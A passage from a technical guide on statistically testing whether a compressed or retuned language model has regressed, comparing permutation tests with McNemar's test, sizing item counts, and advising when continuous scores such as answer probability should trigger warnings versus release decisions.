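The signs are random because, if the two versions are equally good, either could have produced either score. Suppose the probability of the correct answer falls by 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.03 on four items and rises by 0.02 on a fifth. Of the 32 ways to assign the signs, two give an average fall at least as large as the observed one, so the exact p-value is 2 ÷ 32, or about 0.06. If just one of the five items changed from right to wrong, the exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.5.

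When Kübler and colleagues applied the permutation test to right-or-wrong marks, it gave practically the same p-values as McNemar's test. They then used it on written answers to TruthfulQA, which they scored by word overlap with the correct answers. For an 8-bit copy of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, the p-value was 0.0014, compared with 0.047 when they first rounded each score to right or wrong. For a 4-bit copy, the two values were 0.00001 and 0.042. The unrounded scores gave lower p-values because rounding discards the size of each change, as it also does with answer probabilities.

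The number of items needed follows from the earlier formula, with the flip rate f replaced by the variance of the differences:

N = 6.18 × s² ÷ δ²,

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and δ the average drop to detect. If s is 0.05, which is an invented but plausible value for a lightly compressed copy, 155 items are enough to detect a drop of 0.01 in answer probability. Detecting a one-point drop in accuracy at a flip rate of 10% takes 6,180. The two drops are not equivalent, however, and a fall of 0.01 in probability may cost far less than a point of accuracy.

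With this sensitivity, even trivial changes easily become statistically significant. With the same s and all 14,042 items of MMLU, an average fall of 0.002 is almost five standard errors. As with accuracy, the tester therefore needs to set the largest acceptable fall in advance and do a control run of the old version.

Logarithmic scores need extra care because a few items can dominate the average. If a correct letter's probability drops from 0.001 to 0.0001, bits per byte rises by 3.3 on that item, more than six times the change on item 2, while answer probability falls by only 0.0009. The model had almost no chance of answering correctly before or after the drop.

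### When to warn and when to decide

For small base models and early checkpoints, accuracy may be too close to chance to be informative. Answer probability or bits per byte is then a better basis for judging whether a model has regressed, provided the drop in performance lasts for several checkpoints.

For a compressed copy of a model, a continuous score works best as a warning. The copy shares the original's style and tokenizer, so a significant fall in the score is unlikely to be due to wording. If accuracy has not fallen, the next step is to read the items whose margins fell most and to run the McNemar test on more questions. Rejecting the copy based on the probabilities alone would be premature, because many users will see only its top answer.

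The decision to release a newly tuned model should be based on accuracy, since tuning changes style and confidence so much. Relative probability and margin can still help find the subjects where losses are concentrated.

Some software uses the model's probabilities directly, for instance to send a question to a human whenever the model's confidence is below 0.7. In the opening example, such software would send item 2 to a human when using the new version, though it handled that item automatically with the old one. For the operator, that change is a regression even if accuracy stays the same.
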